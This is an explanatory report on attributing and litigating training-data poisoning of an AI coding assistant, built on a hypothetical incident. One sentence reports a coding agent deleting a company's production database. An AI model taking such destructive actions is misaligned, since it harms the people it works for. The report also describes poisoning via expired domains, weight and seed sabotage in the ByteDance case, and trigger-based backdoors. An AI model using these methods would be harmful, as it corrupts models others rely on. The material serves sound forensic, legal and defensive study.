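Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents separately, sometimes years later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) shows how an attacker can exploit the delay. If a domain's owner stops paying for it and it expires, anyone can buy it and change what the old addresses return. The researchers found that an attacker could buy enough expired domains to control a modest fraction of many popular datasets, but they found no sign that anyone was already doing so.

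Suppose a list made in 2021 includes a harmless web page. The page's domain expires in 2023, a stranger buys it in February 2024 and poisons the page, and a developer downloads the page in May. An investigator who looks up the page in the 2021 list would suspect its original owner, who had nothing to do with the poison.

Hashes and archived copies can correct this mistake if they come from the right dates:

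- **A hash from 2021** shows that the page had changed by the time the developer downloaded it, and would have let the developer reject the new version. It would also lead the developer to reject pages whose owners had only fixed a typing error.
- **A hash from May 2024** identifies exactly what the developer received, but gives no indication of when the page changed or who changed it.
- **An archived copy** shows what the web archive received on a certain date. The page may have changed between two archive visits, and a website can send one version to an archive and another to a developer's downloading program.
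- **Registration records** can show that the domain changed hands in February 2024, although they often conceal the buyer's name.

A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed, so a page that was already poisoned in 2021 would still match at every stage.

### An account name is not a person

The 20 files in the incident came from a code-hosting site, which probably has better records than the open web. Most such sites use Git, a program that gives every saved version of a project a hash covering both the files and their earlier history, so altering an old file changes the hashes that follow. But Git takes the author's name, email address and date from the user's computer, so an uploader can put a false date on a file or enter another programmer's name. The site's own record of which account uploaded the file, and when, is more reliable.

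That record still identifies only an account. Someone may have stolen the password, several people may share the login, or the account's owner may have copied the files from another project without reading them. The tracing tool may also have flagged an innocent person's file. Network addresses, payment details and messages between users can help, but usually only the site or an internet provider has them.

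The person behind the account may also have written the files for a legitimate reason. Security teachers publish deliberately insecure programs for students to practise on, and a file that skips a certificate check could easily be one of those. Its author would have made the code insecure on purpose without intending to corrupt a model.

Some people openly poison their own work. Nightshade, a free tool from the research group that built Poison Forensics, makes changes to pictures that people barely notice but that distort what an image generator learns from them. Artists use it to discourage companies from training on their pictures without permission. An artist who announces this has more or less admitted to supplying the poison, but could argue that the developer had no right to take the pictures and had been warned.

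Intent is therefore easier to judge from the files and their context than from the account that uploaded them. A notice that the code is a classroom exercise suggests an innocent explanation, while 20 files that new accounts uploaded within a few days look more like a coordinated attack.

### ByteDance and its former intern

Tampering from inside a company leaves different evidence. In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, said that an intern had maliciously interfered with its model training that summer. According to TechNode's *doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting bytedance ai training* (2024), the company also said that its online services were unaffected and that rumours of millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing district court for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million.

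Tian gave a long account of the affair on a podcast in October 2026, and five named former colleagues supported a written statement that contradicts it. TMTPost's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares both with an internal notice that ByteDance issued in 2024.

| | Tian's account | ByteDance's notice | Former colleagues' statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | About five times over roughly ten days | June to July 2024 | March to July 2024 |
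| What | Used a program written by GPT to stop or stall training jobs | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Altered a model's weights and the shared training software |
| Whose work | One other intern's | The team's research projects | Two projects, one of them a large team effort |

Tian says the aim was to stop that intern from mistreating colleagues, while the notice attributes the attacks to discontent over how the team shared its resources.

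The colleagues' statement describes a kind of evidence that nobody has in the invented incident. It reproduces a code change that they say Tian submitted to the company's internal repository in March 2024. The change mixes random noise into the weights of a text model that another project relied on, then rescales them so that their overall size looks normal. That project recovered when its lead author downloaded a fresh copy of the weights, and nobody suspected sabotage at the time.

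On 30 July, according to the statement, a team member found altered training software on one machine. The original software shuffled the data with a fixed seed, but the altered version used the machine's clock instead. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had logged in. Tian said the visit was to study the code, and the team had too little evidence to go further that day. The next day another colleague found a collection of scripts in Tian's personal directory, which the team then compared with months of unexplained faults.

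A login record proves access but not what someone did afterwards, so the scripts matter more. The statement also alleges that an installation script restored the altered files' original dates and ownership details, which would have misled anyone who relied on those alone. Changing the seed would have disrupted training, and without a fixed seed nobody could repeat a run exactly. The alleged tampering would therefore also have destroyed the information that a later retraining experiment needs.

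The statement comes from people who regard themselves as victims, and Tian disputes most of it. But Tian admits to interfering with another intern's jobs, so the two sides mainly disagree about how much Tian interfered.

It is also hard to tell which faults the interference caused, since large training runs often fail without interference. Huxiu's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) notes that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, a run on 500 chips would stop about once every four days. The former colleagues say that their larger project at first stopped every day or two and later could not run for even two or three hours. If that is accurate, ordinary hardware faults were probably not the only cause, though bugs in the new project could account for some of the extra failures.

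The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit all wages from the internship, according to a ruling seen by Bloomberg and reported in ifeng's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). It rejected the 8 million yuan tort claim and the demand for a public apology, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance appealed, and TMTPost described the appeal as pending on 17 October 2026. The press accounts don't give the court's reasons, so the result can't be read as a finding that the wider sabotage did not happen.

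This case shows why an insider is easier to identify than a stranger on the internet, although no customer was harmed and it was not data poisoning in the strict sense, since most of the alleged tampering was with software and weights. Employees and interns work under named accounts on machines the company controls. Only a limited number of people could have reached the altered file, and the company can question them, search their work directories and sue them under their contracts. The unknown contributor in the incident has no contract with the vendor and may have left only an account name on someone else's website.

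Insiders also have ways to avoid detection. The former colleagues say Tian sat in on the meetings about the faults and changed the code to avoid whatever the team planned to check next. An employee with enough access can alter the logs or use a colleague's account.

The vendor in the incident should therefore check its logs, which no one else has, to see whether its own staff added the 20 files. If its download program fetched them from the code host along with thousands of others, the outside contributor remains the likely source. If they first appeared in the dataset under an employee's login, with no matching download, the employee becomes the main suspect.

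## What can a victim do when the developer holds the evidence?

The client and its customers cannot check the vendor's logs themselves. They can ask the vendor for its records, ask a court to order disclosure, or use legal rules that let them win without those records. Which option works depends partly on what evidence they already have and how long the remaining evidence will last.

### White-box, grey-box and black-box access

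In their August 2026 framework, Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can access. With white-box access, the investigator has the model's parameters, training data and training settings. With grey-box access, the investigator has the logs, system prompts, retrieval store and settings of a system in use, but not the parameters or training data. With black-box access, the investigator sees only inputs and outputs.

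| Party | Access | What it can do without help |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | White-box for its own fine-tuning | Scan the model, trace the line, retrain without the 20 files |
| Base-model developer | White-box for the base model | Check whether the base model already had the fault |
| Client | Black-box, or partly grey-box if it kept its prompts | Replay the prompt on whatever version the vendor now sells |
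| Customers | None | Nothing, because they never used the assistant |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that real access is often a mixture, such as logs without the system prompt. They consider grey-box access the most common, because many companies run systems built on someone else's model.

### The order in which evidence disappears

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with memory and leaving disks for later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI systems, from the shortest-lived to the longest-lived:

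1. The chips' working memory while the model writes its answer
2. The complete text the model received, including the system prompt and any retrieved pages
3. Network traffic and requests to other tools, while in transit
4. The memory of the computers that run the service
5. Logs of requests and replies
6. The retrieval store
7. Records of an agent's actions, and its saved memory
8. The model's parameters and checkpoints
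9. The training data and the records of how the developer used it

The first four usually vanish within moments unless someone was already recording them. In the incident, the intruder struck months after the programmer accepted the line, so the client must rely on somebody having kept a log. The last two survive longest and are the best evidence of poisoning, but the vendor has them, so the party harmed first is often the least able to get the evidence that would explain what happened.

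Evidence decays in this order when nobody interferes, but a vendor can delete a training set in seconds, wherever it falls on the list. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold and have not tested it on a collection of real investigations. The workflow is a sensible checklist, but an expert could not present it to a court as an established standard.

### When the vendor replaces the model

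Suppose the client complains in June about a line that the assistant wrote in January, and the vendor has updated the assistant twice since then. Running the same prompt on the current version would reveal little about the version that wrote the line.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that investigators need model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record linking an output to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents that produced it. A provider could supply this by signing each reply together with a hash of the model and its settings. The version name displayed by a service is much weaker evidence, because the customer has to trust the provider that the model behind the name hasn't changed.

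Attestation would help the client prove exposure, since it would show whether the version that wrote the line came before or after the vendor trained on the 20 files. But attestation doesn't preserve the model, so if the vendor has deleted the January version, the signed hash identifies a model that nobody can run. The vendor could try to rebuild it from the files, settings and seeds if it kept all of them.

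A victim should write to the developer immediately and ask it to keep the model, training files, logs and random seeds. In US federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records. If it loses them and the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A developer that deletes old models on a fixed schedule, before anyone complains, will probably face no penalty.

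### Needing evidence to get evidence

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) reviews lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and finds that many ended before trial because claimants could not justify their requests for evidence. The information they needed to do so was in the evidence the other side was withholding.

Cen and colleagues' clearest example is TrueAllele, a program that prosecutors use to interpret DNA samples. They found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to its source code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21. In one of these, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California court reasoned that the defence expert already understood the program's method from patents and published articles, but a description of the method would not reveal a mistake in the code.

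In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court ordered access to TrueAllele's source code. It noted that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies supporting it. The defence also had evidence about FST, a similar program whose code left out some of the DNA data. The documentation did not mention this omission, which could make a suspect look more likely to be guilty. The defence knew about it only because another court had already ordered the release of FST's code.

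The 21 refusals in 24 proceedings are a warning to claimants in poisoning cases, but they don't establish how often such claimants would lose. All 24 proceedings concerned one company's product, and judges may have followed one another's rulings. They also concerned source code in criminal cases, whereas a poisoning claimant would be seeking training data in a civil case.

The client can use published research much as the defence in *Pickett* used FST. Gao and colleagues' experiments make the client's suspicion plausible enough to investigate, but they are not evidence that the vendor's model was poisoned.

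The vendor may also argue that its model is irrelevant because a human made the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), the government described its visa-processing software as a tool for displaying information, and the court did not give the applicant access to the officers' working notes. Families suing the insurer UnitedHealth had more success against a similar argument. UnitedHealth said its algorithm only guided care decisions, but it had promised in its policies that physicians would make them, so the court let the contract claim proceed. In the incident, the vendor will point out that the programmer accepted the line. The client's answer would be stronger if the vendor had promised secure suggestions in the contract.

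### Why developers resist

Developers have legitimate reasons to refuse some requests. A list of training data can help a rival build a competing product, and a court can't undo a leak. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case, Meta said it withheld the mixture of data used to train its Llama 2 model for competitive reasons.

Logs raise privacy problems because they contain other people's conversations. In the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI cited privacy when it objected to an order to keep chats its users had deleted. The newspaper needed logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample with users' identities removed, so privacy can be a reason to edit logs rather than withhold them. A coding assistant's logs may contain other clients' unpublished programs, which are harder to anonymize.

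The burden of producing and searching training data is also an obstacle. The *Kadrey* court limited disclosure to post-training data because the raw dataset was "massive" by comparison. In the *New York Times* case, OpenAI let the publishers search its training data on two of its machines. After the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and results on one machine were deleted, and each side blamed the other. The publishers then asked OpenAI to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, a request OpenAI called unreasonable. The parties eventually agreed on a search for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles.

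These arguments would be weaker coming from the vendor in the incident. Its 80,000 files were already public, though its selection of them may be a trade secret, and retraining the model would be cheap. A court could appoint an independent expert to retrain it on the vendor's computers and report only the results. The base model's developer could object much more convincingly to a search of its whole pretraining set.

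### A proposed test for access

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges. Courts are free to ignore it, but it draws on principles they already use.

First, the judge compares the evidence each side has. The request for access fails if the claimant could prove the claim without it, or could not prove the claim even with everything the developer has.

Second, the judge compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the basis of the claim. The request passes if

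benefit of request / risk of request ≥ benefit of baseline / risk of baseline

The benefit is roughly what the claimant would have to spend to obtain equivalent access some other way. The risk is the developer's possible loss, taking into account how likely it is. With invented figures for the incident, the comparison might look like this:

| Access | Benefit to the client | Risk to the vendor | Ratio |
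|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: send prompts to the version that wrote the line | $50,000 | $10,000 | 5 |
| The 80,000 files and the training settings | $120,000 | $20,000 | 6 |
| A copy of the fine-tuned model | $200,000 | $100,000 | 2 |

The client would get the files but not the copy of the model.

Third, the developer may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing on its own premises. The substitute must be equally useful for what the claimant wants to prove and have at least as good a ratio of benefit to risk. A developer that cares more about secrecy than about winning could instead let the court draw an adverse inference, in which the court assumes that the withheld evidence would have hurt the developer's case.

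The test has two weaknesses in a poisoning case. The baseline may be too low, because prompting the assistant can show that it skips certificate checks but not why. That is enough for a claim over a defective product but not for one against the contributor. The first step may also be impossible to apply. It depends on whether the client could prove its claim with everything the vendor has, and nobody will know that until someone has used the files to retrain the model.

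### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), addresses the same circular problem by setting a low threshold for access to evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant may also have to compile new documents. But Article 9 does not set rules for disclosure by third parties such as the code host.

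It is not yet clear how much evidence makes a claim plausible. EU competition law has a similar rule. According to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the standard for accessing evidence in competition damages cases*, the EU's highest court expects claimants to justify requests for disclosure with the evidence reasonably available to them, and lets national courts reject vague requests. Judges may take the same approach in cases about defective products.

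Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds presumptions that the defendant can rebut:

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose evidence it was required to disclose | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
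| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last presumption could matter most for AI. The European Union lists machine learning as a kind of complexity that can make proof excessively difficult, and claimants do not have to explain how an AI system's inner workings cause the difficulty. They still have to show that a defect or causal link is "likely". This threshold would make a real difference to claimants in Germany, where the usual standard of proof is higher, but would change less where courts already decide on the balance of probabilities.

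All these presumptions concern the product's defect and the harm it caused, so the victim doesn't have to prove poisoning. Under Article 13, the vendor also can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the contributor or the intruder.

Poisoning may instead give the vendor a defence. Under Article 11, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A vendor could cite the research on undetectable backdoors, but would have to show that the backdoor in its own model was that hard to find. The defence would not help the client, since an ordinary code review could have found the missing check. Some countries, including Finland, exclude the defence.

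The directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which has no comparable disclosure rules or presumptions. A major software update made after the new rules take effect can count as a new product, so retraining the assistant might bring it under them.

Each country also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had done so (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and 12 with draft laws. Finland and Sweden had proposed wording that might make the "excessive difficulties" presumption easier to use. If a country misses the deadline, claimants generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret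 existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The directive compensates only individuals, so the client cannot use it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would also have covered businesses and let courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on each country's law.

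### Inferring fault or a defect in the US

US claimants have less need for a special disclosure rule because, once a lawsuit gets past an early challenge, each side can demand relevant and proportionate evidence from the other and can subpoena outsiders. But Cen and colleagues note that courts protect outsiders more strongly than the parties to the case. The vendor is an outsider if the customers sue only the client.

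Two older doctrines can help a claimant who doesn't know exactly what went wrong. *Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", lets a jury infer negligence from the accident. It comes from an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man below. Barrels don't usually fall from windows unless someone has been careless, and the warehouse owner controlled the barrel. Courts traditionally ask whether the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, whether the defendant controlled the cause, and whether the claimant was free of blame.

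The client would struggle to use this against the vendor, because carefully built code models sometimes write insecure code too, and the client's own programmer decided whether to accept the line. The customers could more easily use it against the client, which controlled the software it shipped. They may not need it, because the client's change history could show directly that nobody reviewed the code.

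The malfunction doctrine lets a claimant prove a product defect with circumstantial evidence, as *res ipsa loquitur* does for negligence. The claimant has to show that the incident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, and that it was not caused entirely by something other than a defect present at the time of sale. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), a family blamed a kitchen fire on a refrigerator's wiring, and the manufacturer blamed grease on the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because the family's experts had offered evidence that the stove was not to blame. The family did not have to identify the exact fault in the wiring.

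In the incident, the claimant would have to rule out a malicious instruction in the programmer's files and the programmer's own habits. It would not have to prove whether poison or careless training code was the cause, since either would have been in the model when the vendor sold it. It would be harder to establish that one insecure suggestion amounts to a defect. An assistant that skips the check in 60% of replays looks defective, but one that skips it in 1% may be performing as well as any other. The claimant would also have to persuade the court that the assistant is a product.

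Neither doctrine helps the victim against the contributor. A jury can infer that someone was careless or that a product was faulty, but it cannot infer from the missing check who uploaded the files.

### What records does the AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to record events automatically. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this requirement until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for those connected with regulated products. Systems already on the market are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly.

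Sources disagree on when the duty to report serious incidents begins. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, says the duty will apply from the two later dates. The later dates make more sense in practice because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then.

Once the duty applies, a provider will usually have 15 days to report an incident. It must also investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the cause. These rules give some protection against hasty updates, but they do not require the provider to give the evidence to a victim.

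These rules would probably not help in the incident even after 2028, because a general coding assistant is not among the listed high-risk uses. The required logs also record how a system operates, so they would be better evidence of the programmer's prompt than of the 20 files. Where the law does require logs, a court can presume under the Product Liability Directive that a product without them was defective.

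Article 55 already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) distinguishes this duty from the high-risk rules. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* (act legal) describes a reporting scheme in which these developers keep the documentation for at least five years. If the base model is in this category, its developer may have useful records, but its reports go to regulators. The EU's AI Office can also order companies it supervises to keep data and give it access to their systems, but it may use what it collects only to enforce the Act.

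### Who can win without proving poisoning?

| Claim | In the EU | In the US | Must the claimant prove poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers against the client, for stolen data | Good prospects under data protection law | Possible, but many courts reject negligence claims for purely financial loss | No |
| Customers against the vendor, for stolen data | Difficult, because the new directive excludes data leaks | Difficult for the same reason as above, and the programmer's choice intervened | No |
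| Customers against the client, if the intruder had also destroyed personal files | Strong under the new directive | Possible, if the court treats software as a product and the files as property | No |
| Client against the vendor | Depends on the contract and national law | Depends on the contract, with broad access to evidence | Only if the alleged breach concerns poisoned data |
| Anyone against the contributor | Very difficult | Very difficult | Yes |

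The customers' best claim in the EU is against the client. Under data protection law, a company that holds personal data has to prove that its security was appropriate, even when a criminal stole the data. The client would have to explain why it shipped software without a basic check, and the assistant's training would hardly matter. The customers would still have to prove harm, which can include a well-founded fear that someone will misuse their data.

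If the intruder had also deleted customers' family photographs, the new directive could apply too, provided the client released its software after the directive took effect. The missing check would be the defect, and the court could presume that it caused the damage, because tampering by an intruder is a typical result of such a defect. Customers who could restore the photographs from a backup at no cost would have no material loss, and so no claim under the directive.

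They are in a much worse position if the client has gone bankrupt. They would then have to show that the vendor was careless or that its assistant was defective, and they could not rely on the directive's disclosure rules or presumptions if the only harm was a theft of data. In the US, they could demand the vendor's records once they had a valid claim against it, but a court might dismiss the case before they saw any records, because of the ban on recovering purely financial loss.

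The contributor is the hardest defendant to hold liable. The directive generally does not apply to free software shared outside a business, so someone who uploads files as a hobby is unlikely to count as a manufacturer. A claimant would have to bring an ordinary claim for deliberate harm, with evidence for all five findings, most of which the vendor and the code host hold.

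## What must be established before an insurer pays?

An insurer may pay for the theft even if nobody identifies the contributor. Some insurance reimburses the policyholder's own costs, such as investigating a break-in, and liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to others. The wording of the policy determines what the client or vendor must prove. Proof of poisoning can help a claim under one policy and hurt it under another.

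### Who has to prove what?

The policyholder first has to show that the loss falls within the cover. The insurer then has to show that an exclusion applies. Both normally have to meet the civil standard of proof.

This division matters most when nobody knows the cause. In 1976 the cargo ship *Popi M* sank in calm water off Algeria. The owners blamed a collision with a submarine, which their policy would have covered, and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine collision extremely improbable but accepted it because the insurers' explanation was also doubtful. The House of Lords reversed the decision in *Rhesa Shipping v Edmunds* (1985), because a judge can also find that the owners have not proved any cause. A vendor whose policy covers only attacks could lose in the same way if it rules out bad documents and altered system prompts but deliberate poisoning still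 seems unlikely.

An unknown cause is less of a problem for the policyholder under an "all-risks" policy, which covers any accidental loss it does not exclude. The policyholder doesn't have to identify the cause, so the insurer bears the loss if nobody can. Property insurance often works this way, but most cyber and liability policies list the events they cover.

US liability insurers often have to pay for the policyholder's lawyers before anyone proves anything. This duty to defend usually arises as soon as a lawsuit contains allegations that the policy might cover, even if they turn out to be false. The insurer might therefore pay for the vendor's defence without anyone examining the vendor's 80,000 files.

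An insurer will want a fuller account of the loss itself. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, propose that the evidence should let an outsider answer five questions: what state the system was in, what inputs it received, what controls applied, what it did, and how that caused the loss. They think a reliable record of the model version, settings, prompt, retrieved text and output is usually enough, without an exact replay. They make an exception where the parties dispute the model's behaviour itself, because the insurer may then need the vendor's saved model. Most arguments about poisoning would involve such a dispute. They have not tested their proposal on a large set of real claims.

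| Policy | Who might claim | What usually brings a loss within the cover | Does poisoning matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Client | An intruder, or a loss of personal data | Rarely |
| Cyber | Vendor | An attack on its own systems | Yes, because the poison may be the only attack |
| Technology errors and omissions | Vendor | A customer's claim that the product failed | Usually not, but it can affect dates and deductibles |
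| General liability | Client or vendor | Injury to people or damage to property | No, if the policy excludes generative AI |
| Performance guarantee | Vendor | A measured shortfall in performance | No |

### Is poisoned training data a "security failure"?

Cyber policies commonly cover a "security failure", which they define in terms such as unauthorised access to the policyholder's computers or malicious code entering them. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) points out that this wording assumes an intruder. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds, using valid credentials. There was no attacker, so a cyber policy might not have covered the loss.

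The client in the incident has a conventional claim if the intruder got into its servers. If the intruder instead intercepted traffic on a café's wireless network, nobody entered the client's computers, and the client would need a policy that also covers the loss of personal data in its care. Either way, the client does not have to explain why the assistant wrote the line. The insurer is more likely to check whether the client promised, when it applied for cover, that someone would review its security code.

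The vendor is in a harder position because the contributor never entered its network. The vendor's own program downloaded the 20 files from a public site. The vendor could argue that the files were malicious code, but the insurer would answer that they were ordinary-looking programs, which the vendor's computers read as training text and never ran. The vendor would at least have to show that somebody planted the files on purpose, though it might not have to show who did.

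Some insurers have tried to settle the question in advance. AXA XL's *Gen AI endorsement for CyberRiskConnect*, a product sheet from January 2025, describes an endorsement (a policy amendment) that covers data poisoning, which the sheet calls "a type of cyber-attack". The cover is for companies building their own generative AI models. Insurance Post's *Axa XL extends cyber cover to internal GenAI risks* adds that the endorsement does not cover risks from popular chatbots such as ChatGPT. The client only uses an assistant, so it probably would not be covered. The vendor might qualify, although an insurer could dispute whether fine-tuning another company's model counts as building one's own.

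The product sheet defines poisoning as "manipulating or contaminating" training data. Contamination can be accidental, unlike an attack. If the 20 files were copies of one bad tutorial, the vendor and AXA XL could each cite a different part of the description. The sheet is only a summary, and the outcome would depend on the policy.

Wording like this gives policyholders a reason to allege poisoning. A cyber policy might not cover an assistant's ordinary mistake, because there was no attack, but it might cover the same mistake if somebody planted the data behind it. An insurer will therefore want more evidence than a list of suspicious files.

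### Cover for mistakes

Technology errors and omissions insurance protects a company when customers claim that its product or service failed and cost them money. It fits the client's claim against the vendor best, because the client can simply allege that the assistant wrote insecure code.

A company can owe compensation for an AI system's mistake without anyone finding out what caused it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay CAD 812.02 after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. Leung and colleagues note that the decision does not show that the airline produced records of the prompt, the model or the documents behind the answer. An errors and omissions insurer could have to decide whether to pay a similar judgment against a vendor it insures without knowing whether poisoning was involved.

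Who planted the files matters more if it was one of the vendor's employees. These policies usually exclude the policyholder's own deliberate wrongdoing, though many still cover a company when an employee acted without its knowledge.

General liability insurance covers injury to people, damage to property, and certain other wrongs, including some invasions of privacy. It is poorly suited to claims over stolen data because standard US policy forms do not treat electronic data as tangible property. It would be more relevant if the assistant had written the control software for a boiler that later exploded.

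Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude such losses with standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, a unit of the analytics company Verisk that drafts policy forms for the industry. *Exclusion* (Insurance Services Office, 2025) applies to injuries from a company's products and finished work, and excludes "'bodily injury' or 'property damage' arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'". A second form excludes only personal and advertising injury, which includes privacy claims. The broadest form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury.

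Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from a US insurance agents' association, gives the forms' definition of generative AI. It covers systems that learn from data and can create "text, images, audio, video or code", so it includes a coding assistant. Many US courts read "arising out of" as requiring only some causal connection. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurance broker's alert, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one factor in a loss.

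If the boiler exploded, the insurer would have to prove only that the assistant's code contributed to the explosion. Poisoned code and ordinary bad code would be treated the same, so the policyholder would gain nothing by proving which it was. Insurers can choose whether to add these forms, and *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that they have moved from "discussing to implementing" AI exclusions.

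### Policies written for AI

Other insurers now advertise cover for AI failures. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 threats with 26 products and exclusions on the market as of May 2026. It lists eight products whose public materials claim to cover data poisoning, including those of Armilla, Munich Re, Coalition and AXA XL. This count is an upper bound, because the team relied mainly on marketing material and did not examine the contracts.

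The survey lists insecure AI-generated code as a separate threat from poisoning. Armilla and Coalition claim to cover both, while AXA XL and Munich Re take no public position on insecure code. The incident fits both descriptions, so the vendor's policy could determine whether it must prove that poisoning caused the insecure code.

A performance guarantee avoids the question of cause. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has offered one called aiSure since 2018. The vendor promises customers a certain level of model performance, and Munich Re backs the promise. Public descriptions tie payment to underperformance rather than to any particular cause, although the contracts may contain exclusions. The best-known use of aiSure is for model drift, a gradual decline in performance as real-world data become less like the training data.

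A backdoor may not lower measured performance enough for such a guarantee to pay. Suppose the vendor guarantees that its assistant will write insecure code on no more than 3% of tasks, and the normal rate is 2%. A backdoor raises the rate to 60%, but only on the one task in a thousand that contains the trigger. The overall rate rises to about 2.06%, so the guarantee pays nothing. The guarantee would be more likely to pay if the poisoning made the model worse at everything.

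Even a policy that clearly covers an AI loss may pay only part of it. Salangsang gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that limits AI claims to $500,000. The client would therefore do better to describe its loss as an ordinary data theft, if the policy allows it.

### When did the loss happen?

Poison can lie dormant through several policy periods. Suppose the incident unfolds like this:

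| Date | Event | Policy for which the date may matter |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The vendor trains on the 20 files | Vendor's errors and omissions |
| January 2026 | The assistant writes the line | Vendor's errors and omissions |
| June 2026 | The intruder steals the data | General liability |
| August 2026 | The client discovers the theft | Client's cyber policy, for its own costs |
| October 2026 | The client demands compensation | Vendor's errors and omissions |

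General liability policies usually cover injury or damage that happens during the policy period, whenever the victim complains. Errors and omissions policies are usually "claims-made", which means they cover claims that arrive during the period. They may also have a retroactive date and exclude claims over conduct before it, according to an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich in *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026).

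If the vendor's retroactive date is 1 July 2025, its insurer can argue that the mistake was training on unscreened files in March 2025, before that date. The vendor can reply that it made a new mistake each time it supplied the faulty assistant. Proof that the 20 files caused the line would strengthen the insurer's argument, so the vendor may not want to find it.

A merger can also leave a gap in coverage. If another company bought the vendor in September 2025, the vendor's old policy might exclude claims involving any conduct after the merger, and the new policy might exclude those involving any conduct before it. The vendor trained the model before the merger and kept selling it afterwards, so both policies might exclude a claim about the model. Halbreich calls these "straddle" claims.

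The cause can also determine the number of claims, because policies commonly treat claims with a shared cause as one. Suppose 100 clients each claim $40,000 from the vendor, and the vendor must pay the first $50,000 of every claim. If the losses came from 100 unrelated errors, the insurer pays nothing. If they came from the same 20 poisoned files, they form one claim for $4 million, and the insurer pays up to $3.95 million. Here the vendor gains from proving poisoning, although it could also argue that one faulty model links all the claims, whatever made it faulty.

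### When covered and excluded causes combine

A policy may cover one cause of a loss and exclude another. The client's cyber policy, for example, might cover losses caused by intruders but exclude those caused by AI errors. Many courts look for the efficient proximate cause, which is the predominant cause and often set the others in motion. It need not be the last event before the loss.

In *Leyland Shipping v Norwich Union* (1918), a ship torpedoed by a German submarine reached Le Havre but sank there after a gale. The House of Lords held that the torpedo was still the proximate cause. The policy excluded acts of war, so the insurer did not have to pay. The client's insurer could similarly argue that the faulty line left the software open to attack and the intruder merely took advantage. The client would reply that a missing check does not cause a theft unless somebody exploits it.

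Courts differ on whether an insurer must pay when no single cause of a loss predominates. In England, an insurer generally doesn't have to pay if the policy expressly excludes one of two equally effective causes. Florida's highest court has allowed a policyholder to recover when covered and excluded causes combined and none was clearly the main one.

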